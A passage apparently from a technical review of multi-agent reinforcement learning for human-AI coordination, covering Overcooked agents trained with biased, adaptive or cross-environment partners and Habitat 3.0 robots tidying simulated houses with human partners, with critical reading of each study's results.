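Each φ records whether a certain event happened at that time step, such as someone picking up a tomato or serving a soup. Each weight w sets how much this partner likes or dislikes the event. The researchers drew the weights at random and trained each biased partner alongside a helper that pursued the official reward. They then dropped the helpers and removed near-duplicate partners by comparing how often each one caused each event. The final population had 36 members, half biased and half pursuing the official reward. Keeping the near-duplicates made the population larger, but the final agent scored lower with human proxies in two of the three kitchens tested.

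The paper also proves that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it optimal. This guarantee is weak, because a private reward that is always zero makes every action equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal. The theorem therefore does not show that random weights on a short list of events will produce the habits people have, which has to be tested by experiment.

The clearest result comes from tests with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. In Distant Tomato, the agent trained with biased partners scored 277.9 points with this partner, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6. The gap was far smaller or disappeared with scripts whose behavior fitted the official reward better. The advantage of training with biased partners also mostly disappeared with cloned human proxies in the onion-only kitchens, as expected if the clones had no unusual preferences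 to accommodate.

Sixty volunteers then played, about twelve in each of five kitchens. They first played freely, which was meant to bring out different tastes, and ranked the agents by helpfulness. Then they tried to score as high as possible. The agent trained with biased partners ranked highest. In the scored games, it did no better than its rivals in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring but did better in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and both ingredients, it averaged 383 points against 317 for Fictitious Co-Play. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, about 1.4 times a game. With people who preferred onions, it scored nearly as high as the comparison agent, 340 against 344.

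Someone still has to choose the list of events, and the population will lack any preference that the list cannot express. In an independent test, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026, *CooT*) had 36 people play Coordination Ring with four agents, and the one trained with biased partners scored lowest, at 40.5 points. An agent trained with a varied population that pursued only the official reward scored 53.0. Coordination Ring has only one recipe, so a partner's preference for certain ingredients hardly matters, and the original study also found no gain in score there. Biased partners seem to help when people can reasonably want different things, but there is little evidence that they help in general.

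Wang and colleagues' own agent, CooT, came first with 63.5 points, and half of the participants chose it as their best partner. It also depended on biased partners, but the researchers used them to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded games between biased partners and agents trained to suit them. Given the last five rounds with a new partner, the network predicts what an agent suited to that partner would do next. People played only eight rounds with each agent, while in simulation CooT kept improving for about fifteen, so the study may understate what it can do. However, the uncertainty around its score was large (± 9.5), and the study tested only one kitchen.

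### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adjusts to its partner only through whatever its memory has been trained to capture. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent, TALENTS, that explicitly and continually estimates which of several known strategies its partner is following.

The strategies come from recordings of simulated partners playing together. One network compresses a stretch of a player's actions into a few numbers, and a second network uses them to predict what that player does next. Players who behave alike get similar numbers, so the researchers can sort them into clusters and treat each cluster as one strategy. The second network can also generate new partners of each type. TALENTS trains with these generated partners and receives a label for each partner's strategy,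 so it learns a suitable response to each strategy.

With a new partner there is no label, so the agent starts with equal weights on all K strategies and updates them after every action:

v_c = w_c · p_c(b)^η, divided by the sum over all strategies so that the weights add up to 1

new w_c = (1 − α) · v_c + α/K

Here b is the action the partner took, p_c(b) is its probability under strategy c, and η sets how fast the weights change. The second line takes a small share α of the total weight and spreads it evenly across the strategies, so no strategy is ever ruled out. The agent then plays its response to the strategy with the largest weight.

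Suppose there are two strategies, fetching ingredients and serving soup, with η = 1 and α = 0.1. The partner takes an action that has probability 0.6 for a fetcher and 0.2 for a server. The first line moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, and the second line, the sharing step, pulls them back to 0.725 and 0.275. After ten such actions, the partner switches to serving, and each new action is three times as likely for a server as for a fetcher. The weight on serving overtakes the weight on fetching after three of these new actions. Without the sharing step, it would take ten just to make the weights equal. When the researchers swapped simulated partners halfway through a round, an agent without the sharing step failed to switch and lost points for the rest of the round.

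The test with people had 119 participants, recruited online. Each person played in one of three kitchens, with one four-minute round for each of three agents. The kitchens were harder than the 2019 ones, with two recipes, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. Two of the agents were included for comparison. One was the generative agent that Liang and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The other was a plain agent trained as the best response to a partner population, with no estimate of the partner's strategy.

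Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents. People also trusted TALENTS more than the plain agent and found working with it more fluent. Neither difference appeared against the agent of Liang and colleagues, which is the more interesting comparison. The trust result was fairly marginal (p = .04), and trust was one of five questionnaire measures.

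The results come from fewer people than the headline number, because the researchers dropped games in which the person was inactive and questionnaires with wrong answers to trap questions. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their tests, about 86 people remained for the scores and about 64 for the ratings. The researchers also slowed the agents to human speed, which may have interfered with the agents' planning.

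In simulation, TALENTS scored lower than the plain agent in Forced Coordination with all three partner populations, for instance 34 points to 56 with one of them. One cook can't serve anything alone there, so training with many unhelpful partners gave TALENTS little reward to learn from. The researchers also say that it can only cope with new partners who behave somewhat like those it trained with.

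### Partners that adapt back

TALENTS can follow a partner who changes strategy. It still learns to identify what the partner is doing, but people are also trying to work out what the agent is doing. If two people block each other's path and both switch sides, they will block each other again, even though each adapted to what the other just did. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an agent with partners that adapt to it.

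When two adapting agents learn together, they develop private conventions. In the researchers' tests, such pairs succeeded every time with each other but only 19% of the time with other partners. NestRL avoids this by training agents in levels and freezing each level before the next one starts. Level 0 consists of simple scripts, each of which always makes one particular salad. A level-1 agent trains with these scripts and learns to work out which salad its partner is making, then help. The level-2 agent, which is meant to work with people, trains with ten different level-1 agents. Their networks are frozen, but they still adapt their behaviour to what happened in earlier rounds.

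The kitchen has three possible salads. Each needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that the cooks cannot cross, so they have to choose the same salad without talking. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and chose after the scripted partner in 85.5% of rounds, but a pair of agents makes no progress if both wait. The level-2 agent learned to choose first and did so in 79.6% of rounds, and its partner usually followed.

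In simulation, the benefit came more from the training partners than from the network design. The researchers trained each of six existing and new designs both ways. With unfamiliar adaptive partners, the designs succeeded in 35% to 63% of rounds after training with the fixed scripts and in 68% to 92% after training with adaptive partners.

Twenty-five people then played two blocks of five short rounds with the NestRL agent and two blocks with PACE, an earlier method also designed to identify its partner. Teams with NestRL delivered the salad in 79.6% of rounds and teams with PACE in 52.0% (p = .024). The success rate rose over the five rounds with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE. People rated NestRL more adaptive (4.4 vs. 2.6 on a seven-point scale) and felt less rushed with it. They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not significant.

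The study is small, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 4 to 51 percentage points. The study also compared NestRL only with PACE, which had been trained in its original way, with the fixed scripts. In simulation, PACE trained with adaptive partners did as well as NestRL (83% against 82%). The result with people therefore supports the training scheme but provides little evidence about the rest of the agent.

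Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise over the five rounds to the agent, but the people may have done much of the adjusting, because an agent that picks a salad early and sticks to it is easy to follow. Leading like this works only if the partner can follow. In a second simulated kitchen, each partner could make just two of six salads, and the NestRL agent trained for that kitchen learned to pick up one ingredient and watch the reaction before deciding. It succeeded in 77% of rounds. An agent run by the language model GPT-6.1 succeeded in 33% there, compared with 89% when its partners could make every salad. No people have played in that kitchen, although human partners also differ in what they can do.

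## Training across many kitchens

An agent can fail with a person whose habits differ from those of its training partners, such as walking round the counter the other way. It can also fail because the person leads it into a situation that never came up in training. The agents that stood in a corner of Cramped Room when a player left plates on the counters probably failed for the second reason, because they had never trained in a kitchen with plates all over it. An agent needs practice with varied partners to cope with different habits, but to cope with unfamiliar situations it only needs to see more situations in training, and it hardly matters who creates them.

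Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that variety alone explained their 2019 results. Their clone acted more randomly than a self-play agent does, so an agent trained with it passed through more varied states. That might have made the agent better with people whether or not the clone resembled a person. They had two reasons to doubt this. Population-based training is also supposed to make agents more robust, but the agents it produced failed much as the self-play agents did. Their joint planner, which could make a new plan from any state, still did badly with the human proxy.

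The population is weak evidence because its three agents trained together. The planner is better evidence, and shows that a wrong expectation about the partner can hurt performance even when no situation is unfamiliar. It does not show how much of a trained agent's failure comes from wrong expectations and how much from unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed, as a further experiment, training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens. Habits that suit only one kitchen would be useless to such an agent, so self-play might push it towards the general ways of working that people use.

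### Unfamiliar states or incompatible habits

*OvercookedV2* illustrates the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has an odd-numbered bulb and an even-numbered bulb, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees only the lit bulb and has to name the animal. The players gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

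Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a convention, because every bulb reveals the animal whichever button Alice presses. Yet ten pairs trained by self-play each did well together and failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore does not prove that two agents follow incompatible conventions.

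The researchers then looked for the same problem in the five original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with the same amount of practice but different starting points. For the second group, the researchers had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state. Each training round then began from a randomly chosen saved state, and the agent played on with a copy of itself. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times during training. The agents therefore practised in situations created by unfamiliar partners, although they trained only with copies of themselves.

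| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with strangers | Extra starting states: with a copy | Extra starting states: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

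In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the ordinary agents lost almost nothing when paired with strangers. In Forced Coordination, the extra starting states removed nearly all of the loss. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the extra states more than doubled the scores with strangers and eliminated complete failures, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Averaged over the five kitchens, the gap fell from 57 points to about 26. The paper describes the gap as nearly closed in all layouts, which is too strong for the two ring-shaped kitchens, but the figures support its main claim that unfamiliar states cause more than half of the loss.

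Even that share may be a little high. All ten agents drew their starting states from games among themselves, and they were then tested with each other. They had therefore seen traces of each other's habits, and the shared starting states may have led them to develop similar ones. The test also included no people. The plates in Cramped Room show why this matters. Self-play agents in that kitchen score almost as well with unfamiliar self-play agents as with copies of themselves, but none of those partners scatters plates around.

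### When only one cook can see the order

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the original kitchens contain only onions and allow only one recipe, so a cook can be unsure only of where its partner will go. In a real kitchen, a cook may also have to work out which dish the other is making.

*OvercookedV2* introduces a new version of the game to test this kind of coordination. Cooks see only the squares near them, there are several ingredients, and the required recipe varies. The recipe appears on a display that only a nearby cook can read. Cooks lose points for delivering the wrong soup.

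The new kitchens differ in how the cook who can read the display can inform the other. In one type, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to both, for a small points penalty. Another type has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can develop a code by trial and error. The "demo cook" kitchens have neither a button nor feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

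The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. The last column is for agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

| Type of kitchen | Self-play: with a copy | Self-play: with strangers | Extra starting states: with strangers | Fictitious Co-Play: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button reveals the recipe | 154 | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Feedback on deliveries only | 145 | −81 | −55 | 6 |
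| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 |

Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing a code. For example, one cook might put a certain ingredient on the middle counter to signal the recipe. A new partner didn't know the code, so the pair either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from more starting states doesn't help much, because an ingredient on a counter has no fixed meaning for an agent to learn by seeing it more often.

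Dropping an onion into the pot has an obvious meaning, which probably explains why the extra starting states helped so much in the simple demo kitchen. In the larger demo kitchen, those states raised the score with unfamiliar partners only from 40 to 60. Fictitious Co-Play did best with unfamiliar partners where there was a button, but it had a fairly small population and scored poorly overall. No method came close to its self-play score in all the new kitchens. These tests have not included people, who might settle on a sensible signal faster than any of the agents did.

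### Self-play with a new kitchen every round

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They kept self-play and changed the kitchen instead of the partner. Let S(π, ρ; m) be the expected return of agent π and partner ρ in kitchen m. Their agent maximises

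J(π) = E[ S(π, π; m) ], averaged over the kitchens m

A program generates each kitchen by keeping only the walls of one of the five original layouts, then placing at least one onion pile, plate pile, pot and serving area where a cook can reach them. It then adds more of these objects, puts the cooks in random positions, and rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. This gives up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The simulator runs up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so the 3 billion steps of training can take as little as five hours.

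The researchers excluded the original five kitchens from training so they could test the agent on them. The objects in these kitchens were in places new to the agent, but the floor plans were familiar, so the test was easier than one in a completely unfamiliar kitchen.

Varying the kitchen could help with new partners because the agent sees far more states. It also has to learn general behaviour, such as finding the nearest pot that needs an onion, rather than memorise a routine such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing the interact button. The agent also needs a memory. In a simpler grid task, a version without one never earned a positive reward.

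In that task, two agents had to stand on different green squares, and each step cost them a point. Self-play agents trained with the squares in fixed places used a private rule to choose different squares, such as one agent always going up, so they often chose the same square as a stranger. Fictitious Co-Play handled strangers better but failed when the squares moved. The agent trained on random positions scored 0.931 with strangers on an arrangement it had never seen, where a partner that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

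A small change made the task much harder. The researchers added two pink squares, so the agents could now earn points by splitting up over either colour and had more to agree on. The agent trained on random positions, which had appeared to nearly solve the original task, lost more than half of its score, falling to 0.404. It still beat Fictitious Co-Play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083).

In Overcooked, agents trained in one kitchen scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained with varied partners. The cross-environment agent could work in the new kitchens. In simulation, it also did better with unfamiliar partners in the five original kitchens than the agents that had trained there.

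Eighty people then played 200-step games, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Teams with the cross-environment agent scored higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), even though the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in those kitchens. The cross-environment teams scored lower than teams with E3T. E3T trains by self-play in the same kitchen with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and it learns to predict its partner's actions.

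People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent above E3T. They found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often than any other agent. A version with some extra practice in the test kitchen also got significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions is a general norm that helps in almost every kitchen. They also think the agent's willingness to adapt lowered its score when people played badly. Alternatively, it may have been less skilled in kitchens it had never trained in, and people may not have minded because it kept out of their way.

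A later comparison was less favourable. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained several agents and paired each with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method. The cross-environment agent scored lower than Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit (52 against 107), Forced Coordination (81 against 140) and, slightly, Cramped Room (219 against 227). It scored higher only in Coordination Ring (175 against 166). Fictitious Co-Play had the advantage of training in the test kitchens, but it had the same advantage in the 2025 study and lost. Practice in many kitchens clearly helps an agent in new kitchens. Whether it beats practice with varied partners when the kitchen is already known seems to depend on how researchers train the two agents.

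### Varying the kitchen and the partner together

Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners failed. They trained E3T across generated kitchens, with a partner that acted at random half the time. On the original five kitchens, it scored 28 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 131 for the plain cross-environment agent. The combination of changing kitchens and erratic partners made learning very noisy, and the researchers suspect that the agent needed a larger network and longer training.

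*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, by You, Ha and colleagues (2025), describes a more selective approach. They generated 6,000 small kitchens and regularly added frozen copies of the agent to a pool of partners. For each partner, the training program kept a list of the kitchens where the team scored worst and returned to those combinations more often. Twenty people then played with the agent in five unfamiliar kitchens. The agent scored higher than three alternatives, including one trained by self-play on random kitchens, in four of the five kitchens, but not in the hardest one.

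The result is encouraging, though the sample is small. The pool contained only earlier versions of the same agent, and You and colleagues acknowledge that these do not differ much in strategy. A low score is also an imperfect guide to what the agent should practise, because some combinations are so hard that it learns nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety more fully in a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play. In the first stage, they train eight agents separately, each by self-play across generated kitchens. They set two aside for testing and keep an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of the other six, which gives 18 partners. In the second stage, they freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, again across generated kitchens. The new agent maximises

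J(π) = E[ S(π, ρ; m) ], averaged over the kitchens m and the partners ρ

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many partners in one kitchen, while cross-environment cooperation trains it in many kitchens with a copy of itself. Here any partner can appear in any kitchen, so an agent can't do well by learning a good response to each partner in one familiar kitchen.

Practice in many kitchens during the first stage did not remove the partners' private conventions. In Coordination Ring, when partners stood in the bottom left corner with an onion, facing up, some preferred to go up and travel clockwise, while others preferred to go right and travel anticlockwise. The partners had learned to cook almost anywhere, but they still disagreed with each other about as much as Fictitious Co-Play agents that had each trained in a single kitchen. Averaged over the original kitchens, the difference between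 agents' action probabilities in the same states was 0.299 for the partners trained across many kitchens and 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play population.

### Predicting the next state

Because such varied training is hard to learn from, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a second task, which was to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. One part of the network compresses everything the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, zₜ. The agent uses zₜ to choose its action aₜ. A separate part of the network uses zₜ and aₜ to predict the next state, with the loss

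L = E[ −ln p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

Here p is the probability the network gave to the actual next state, so L is small when the network predicts well. Training maximises J(π) − λL, where λ sets the weight given to prediction.

The next state depends on the agent's action, the partner's action and the rules of the kitchen. The network receives the agent's action and can learn the rules because they never change. The main thing it lacks is the partner's action, so to predict the next state well, it has to store in zₜ whatever helps predict that action.

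Suppose a partner is standing at a pot with an onion. An expert drops the onion in with probability 0.9 and a beginner with probability 0.3, and half of all partners are experts. A network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 0.6 every time, which gives an average loss of 0.67. A network that can tell them apart can reduce the loss to 0.47. Training therefore encourages the network to recognise the partner's skill, even without labels for who is an expert.

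Zhang and colleagues found signs that this happened. Using only zₜ, a simple classifier identified the partner as an early, middle or late checkpoint with better-than-chance accuracy, which improved as the game went on. The same approach did not work with the internal state of an agent trained only by cross-environment self-play. In games with people, the players the classifier labelled as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked.

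The agent also acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion while the top pot contained two onions and the nearer, right-hand pot contained one. With a skilled partner, it usually put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it tended to complete the soup in the top pot itself. In simulation, removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with strangers. The researchers caution that zₜ captures a partner's general skill better than what that partner is about to do.

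### New partners in new places

Two tests bear on whether varied partners still help an agent that has practised in many places. One is the two-goal foraging task described earlier. The agent trained by self-play in many positions coped with new positions, but when its partner was also new, it earned only about half as much as the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the loss. Both goals were equally good, and separately trained agents had apparently developed different ways of choosing between them.

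The other test involved 73 people recruited through Prolific. After a tutorial, each person was assigned at random to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring and played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Four of the agents had trained in the test kitchen, with methods that vary the partners or try to identify them. The cross-environment agent and the new agent had not trained there.

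Teams with the new agent had the highest average score across the two kitchens, significantly higher than teams with each of the other five agents. The new agent had also come first with human proxies. In the questionnaires, people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating agent, and said it got in their way least. The 2025 study found that people preferred a partner that scored fewer points, but this study did not.

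The comparison left out E3T, the only agent that had scored higher than cross-environment cooperation when paired with people in 2025, so it is unknown whether the new agent would beat it. The study also can't separate the effects of varied partners and the prediction task, because the cross-environment agent had neither. The foraging test and the experiments without the prediction task suggest that both contribute, but those results come from simulation.

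Unfamiliar states explain much of why self-play agents fail in Overcooked, and training in varied kitchens is an effective way to expose agents to more states. It doesn't remove conventions, though, and some tasks depend heavily on them. Kang and colleagues placed four agents in the middle of a five-by-five grid with four goals around them, and gave them the full 10 points per step only if each stood on a different goal. The agents could divide the goals in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with strangers. The lower score averages less than one point per step, the reward for covering a single goal. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored only 236. Even an agent that had seen every possible position would have to work out which goal each stranger was heading for.

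Their remedy was to create more varied partners in the same environment. During training, a partner loses points for getting near certain states, so it has to find another way to do the job, such as taking a different route to the pot in Overcooked. The agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. It scored 957 with unfamiliar partners in the four-goal task. In a test with 40 people, it also had the highest score in each of the five original kitchens, ahead of E3T and the cross-environment agent. This suggests that an agent meant for one known kitchen may not need practice in billions of others. The result doesn't show that the agent could work anywhere else, because it had trained in each of the five kitchens with settings tuned for each one.

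### Short games in small kitchens

Games with people in the two cross-environment studies lasted 200 steps, half as long as in the 2019 study, so a pair could deliver only a few soups. Zhang and colleagues' participants also played just one game with each agent. That is a fair test of how a person and an agent first play together, but it shows little about whether the agent would keep improving over more games with the same person, or whether people would learn to work around a worse agent.

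Both studies used the same two kitchens, each a loop around a central counter. An agent that is good at giving way has an advantage there that it might not have in a kitchen where the main difficulty is dividing up the jobs. The players could also see the whole kitchen at all times and had only one recipe to make, so the studies did not test the kind of coordination that every method failed at in the newer version of the game.

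The generated kitchens are also much alike. They are small grids in which cooks move one square at a time, and the generator only rearranges pots, onions, plates and serving areas within five sets of walls. It never adds new tools, dishes or rules. Zhang and colleagues expect their agent to be only as general as the partners and kitchens it trains with.

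## Habitat 3.0: tidying a simulated house with a robot

Training with varied partners helps in the small grid kitchens of Overcooked. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of training in furnished houses, where a robot sees only through its own camera and its partner may be in another room. They then paired two of the trained robots with 30 people. With a mixed group of simulated partners, one robot had failed in about half of its rounds and the other in more than a quarter. With people, both succeeded every time, largely because the people adapted to them.

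### The house and the two bodies

Habitat 3.0 is a simulator from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Its houses come from a collection of 211 interiors, most of which recreate actual homes, according to Meta's *Introducing Habitat 3.0* (2023). Puig and colleagues used 37 houses for training, 12 for validation and 10 for testing, so every test took place in a house new to the robot.

The robot is a simulated version of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. A camera on the arm measures how far away things are. The robot also receives the angles of its arm joints, how far it has moved since the start, and the distance and direction to its partner. It gets no information about what the partner is doing or plans to do.

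The robot's partner is an avatar, a human figure that comes in 12 body shapes and can be controlled by a program or a person. To keep the simulation fast, Habitat 3.0 animates walking by repeating one recorded cycle and reaching by moving between stored poses, and it attaches objects directly to the avatar's hand. With these shortcuts, one graphics card running 16 environments at once computes about 1,190 frames a second for a robot and an avatar, compared with 1,345 for two robots.

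The task, called social rearrangement, is to move two objects to new places in the house in as few steps as possible. The objects start on open surfaces, and the robot receives the coordinates of both objects and both destinations, so it never has to search. In training, the reward at each step is

R = 10·[task finished] + 5·[object picked up or put in place] − 5·[collision] − 0.005

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise. One collision carries the same penalty as a thousand steps of delay, but it also ends the training round, so the team loses any reward it could still have earned.

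### A planner with a fixed set of skills

The robot's policy has two layers. The lower layer is a library of skills such as "go to the table" or "pick up the apple". The upper layer, the planner, is a neural network that uses the robot's observations to choose the next skill and the object or piece of furniture to use it on. Reinforcement learning trains only the planner, while the skills stay fixed. To move one object, the planner has to choose four skills in a row: go to the object, pick it up, go to the destination and put it down.

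The planner can also move the robot a short way forwards or backwards, or turn it slightly left or right. When the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the avatar, the program interrupts the current skill and the planner chooses again. This let the robot back out of a narrow corridor to make way for the avatar, or switch to the second object when it saw the avatar picking up the first.

During training, the skills were perfect. The robot had a map of the house, took the shortest path and grasped objects instantly, so the planner only had to learn how to divide the work and keep out of its partner's way.

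### One partner or several

Puig and colleagues trained robots with six different sets of partners and kept everything else the same. One robot had a single partner, an avatar policy that learned alongside it. Another had eight such partners, which differed in their random starting weights. The other four trained with scripted avatars. The smallest scripted set was one avatar that always moved the same object. The next had two avatars, one for each object. The third added an avatar that moved both objects, and the fourth added one that stood still.

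The researchers then tested each robot with ten avatars. Three came from the single-partner training runs, three came from the runs with eight learned partners, and four followed scripts. Of the scripted avatars, one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still. Each robot had already trained with about a third of the ten avatars, so not all of them were "unfamiliar partners".

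Besides success, the researchers measured relative efficiency, which is the number of steps the avatar or person needs alone divided by the number the team needs, as a percentage. A score of 200% means the team needs half as many steps as the avatar or person would alone, and a score below 100% means the robot slows its partner down.

The formula printed in the paper does not match this definition. It divides the number of steps the avatar needs alone by max(L, E), where L is the number of steps the team takes and E is the step limit for a round. A team can't take more than E steps, so the denominator always equals E. Suppose an avatar needs 1,200 steps alone, the team needs 600, and the limit is 1,500. The formula gives 80%, and it would still give 80% if the team needed 1,400 steps. The paper's example, in which a team that halves the time scores 200%, fits the definition instead. The researchers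 probably meant to divide by the smaller of L and E.

| Training partners | Success with training partners | Success with the test group | Relative efficiency with training partners | Relative efficiency with the test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned partner | 98.5% | 50.9% | 159 | 106 |
| One script | 91.2% | 50.4% | 152 | 110 |
| Two scripts | 66.9% | 70.2% | 110 | 102 |
| Three scripts | 77.8% | 71.8% | 119 | 102 |
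| Four scripts | 72.4% | 71.3% | 105 | 104 |
| Eight learned partners | 92.2% | 48.5% | 135 | 100 |

The single-partner robot had learned to move one object and leave the other to its partner. If a new partner went for the other object, the pair finished quickly. If both went for the same one, the second object stayed where it was and the round failed. The robot therefore succeeded almost always with some test partners and almost never with others. Its average of about 50% describes hardly any of the individual pairs, as in the corridor where walkers keep left or right.

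Robots trained with two or more scripts couldn't rely on their partner to take a particular object. They had to watch the partner and take whatever it left. This made them slower and less successful with the partners they had trained with, but their performance dropped little or not at all with the test group.

The test was fairly easy for them, however. The test group's scripted avatars behaved like their training partners, and its learned avatars mostly focused on one object, as the simplest scripts do. Also, a partner can choose from two objects in only four ways (the first, the second, both or neither), so four scripts cover every case. With ten objects there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, too many to script by hand. Puig and colleagues suggest varying other things too, such as how fast the partner moves.

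### Why eight learned partners were not enough

The robot trained with eight learned partners did no better with the test group than the robot trained with one. Separate training runs produced partners that behaved much alike in the simulated house, although they had been a good source of variety in Overcooked.

Szot, Jain and colleagues had already found this in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023), which introduced social rearrangement using two robots instead of a robot and an avatar. The robots tidied a house, set a table and put away groceries. In the table-setting task, most partners in a randomly initialized population reached for the bowl, so an agent trained with them got little practice with partners who reached for the fruit.

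Their remedy was to reward the partners for being different. One network plays all eight partners and receives a number z, from 1 to 8, that determines which partner it should be. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify z from what happened during the round. With S again standing for the expected return of a pair, training maximises

S(π_z, π_z′) + α · ( E[ ln q(z | τ) ] + H )

Here z and z′ are the numbers of the two partners in the round, and τ is the sequence of states that partner z went through. The discriminator gives the correct number the probability q(z | τ), H measures how random the partner's actions are, and α sets how much variety counts. If all eight partners behave identically, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and ln q averages ln(1/8), or about −2.1. If it can always tell them apart, ln q is 0. The partners therefore score higher when they do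 the chores in recognisably different ways.

An agent trained with these partners set the table successfully in 46% of rounds with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 38% for Fictitious Co-Play and 30% for population-based training. Without the discriminator, success fell to 23%, even though the agent still did well with the partners it had trained with. In the tidying task, the agent trained with these partners reached 67% and Fictitious Co-Play 34%. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent were slower than one robot working alone in all three tasks.

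The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fictitious Co-Play, because Szot and colleagues gave it eight training runs, compared with 32 in the Overcooked study. It still suggests that random starting weights can't be relied on for variety in more complicated tasks. No people took part in Szot and colleagues' study. Puig and colleagues did not include the discriminator method among their six robots and instead wrote scripts to ensure variety.

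### When the skills can fail

All the results so far depend on the robot having perfect skills. Puig and colleagues also tested the robot trained with three scripts after replacing its perfect skills with learned ones, which used only the robot's own sensors. They had trained separate networks to walk to a place, pick up an object and put it down, and each succeeded about 90% of the time in training.

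Each object requires four skills in a row, so even at 90% success per skill, the robot would deliver an object in only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of attempts if failures were independent. The measured loss was larger. With familiar partners, success fell from 77.8% to about 41%. With the test group, it fell from 71.8% to 21.4%, and relative efficiency was 76, meaning the robot slowed its partners down. It moved only 12% of the objects, compared with 53% when its skills were perfect.

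The planner had never practised with skills that fail. The researchers expect that further training with such skills would recover some of the loss, but they did not test this. In its announcement, Meta reported that its own methods succeeded 20% of the time on a separate benchmark, in which a physical robot had to find, pick up and deliver unfamiliar household objects. This gives a rough idea of how far physical robots were from perfect skills in 2023.

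### Thirty people at a keyboard

Puig and colleagues tested two of the robots with people, the single-partner robot and the one trained with three scripts. The 30 participants controlled the avatar with a mouse and keyboard. After a short practice session, each played ten rounds alone and ten with each robot, all in one of the test houses. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions between participants, because people got better at the task as they played.

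People took an average of 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the single-partner robot and 1,015 with the three-script robot. These averages give relative efficiencies of 134 and 123. The researchers compared estimated averages instead of calculating a ratio for each round, because nobody played the same round twice, as they would have remembered it. Both robots saved time compared with working alone (p < .0001).

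Every round succeeded, but this shows little about the robots, because a person could finish the task without help. The robot only had to avoid making it impossible. The person could take the other object if the robot went for the one they wanted, or move both if the robot did nothing useful. The scripted avatars could not adapt this way. An avatar scripted to move one object stopped after moving it, even if the other was still in the wrong place. The learned avatars were also inflexible, and most had learned to leave one of the objects to a partner.

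Puig and colleagues observed that people quickly guessed which object the robot was heading for and changed their own plans, or stepped aside to let it pass. In Overcooked, people had similarly learned to keep a corner of the kitchen clear for an inflexible self-play agent. People also compensated for their partners on computer-based tasks. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) paired 99 people with a language-model agent on such tasks, and every pair delivered a result because the people made sure the work got finished.

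The single-partner robot moved 36% of the objects and the three-script robot moved 44%, leaving the rest to the person. Each round had two objects, so the single-partner robot could have moved something in at most 72% of rounds, and only if it never moved both. The person therefore moved both objects in at least 28% of rounds with the single-partner robot and at least 12% with the three-script robot. These rounds are included in the 100% success rate.

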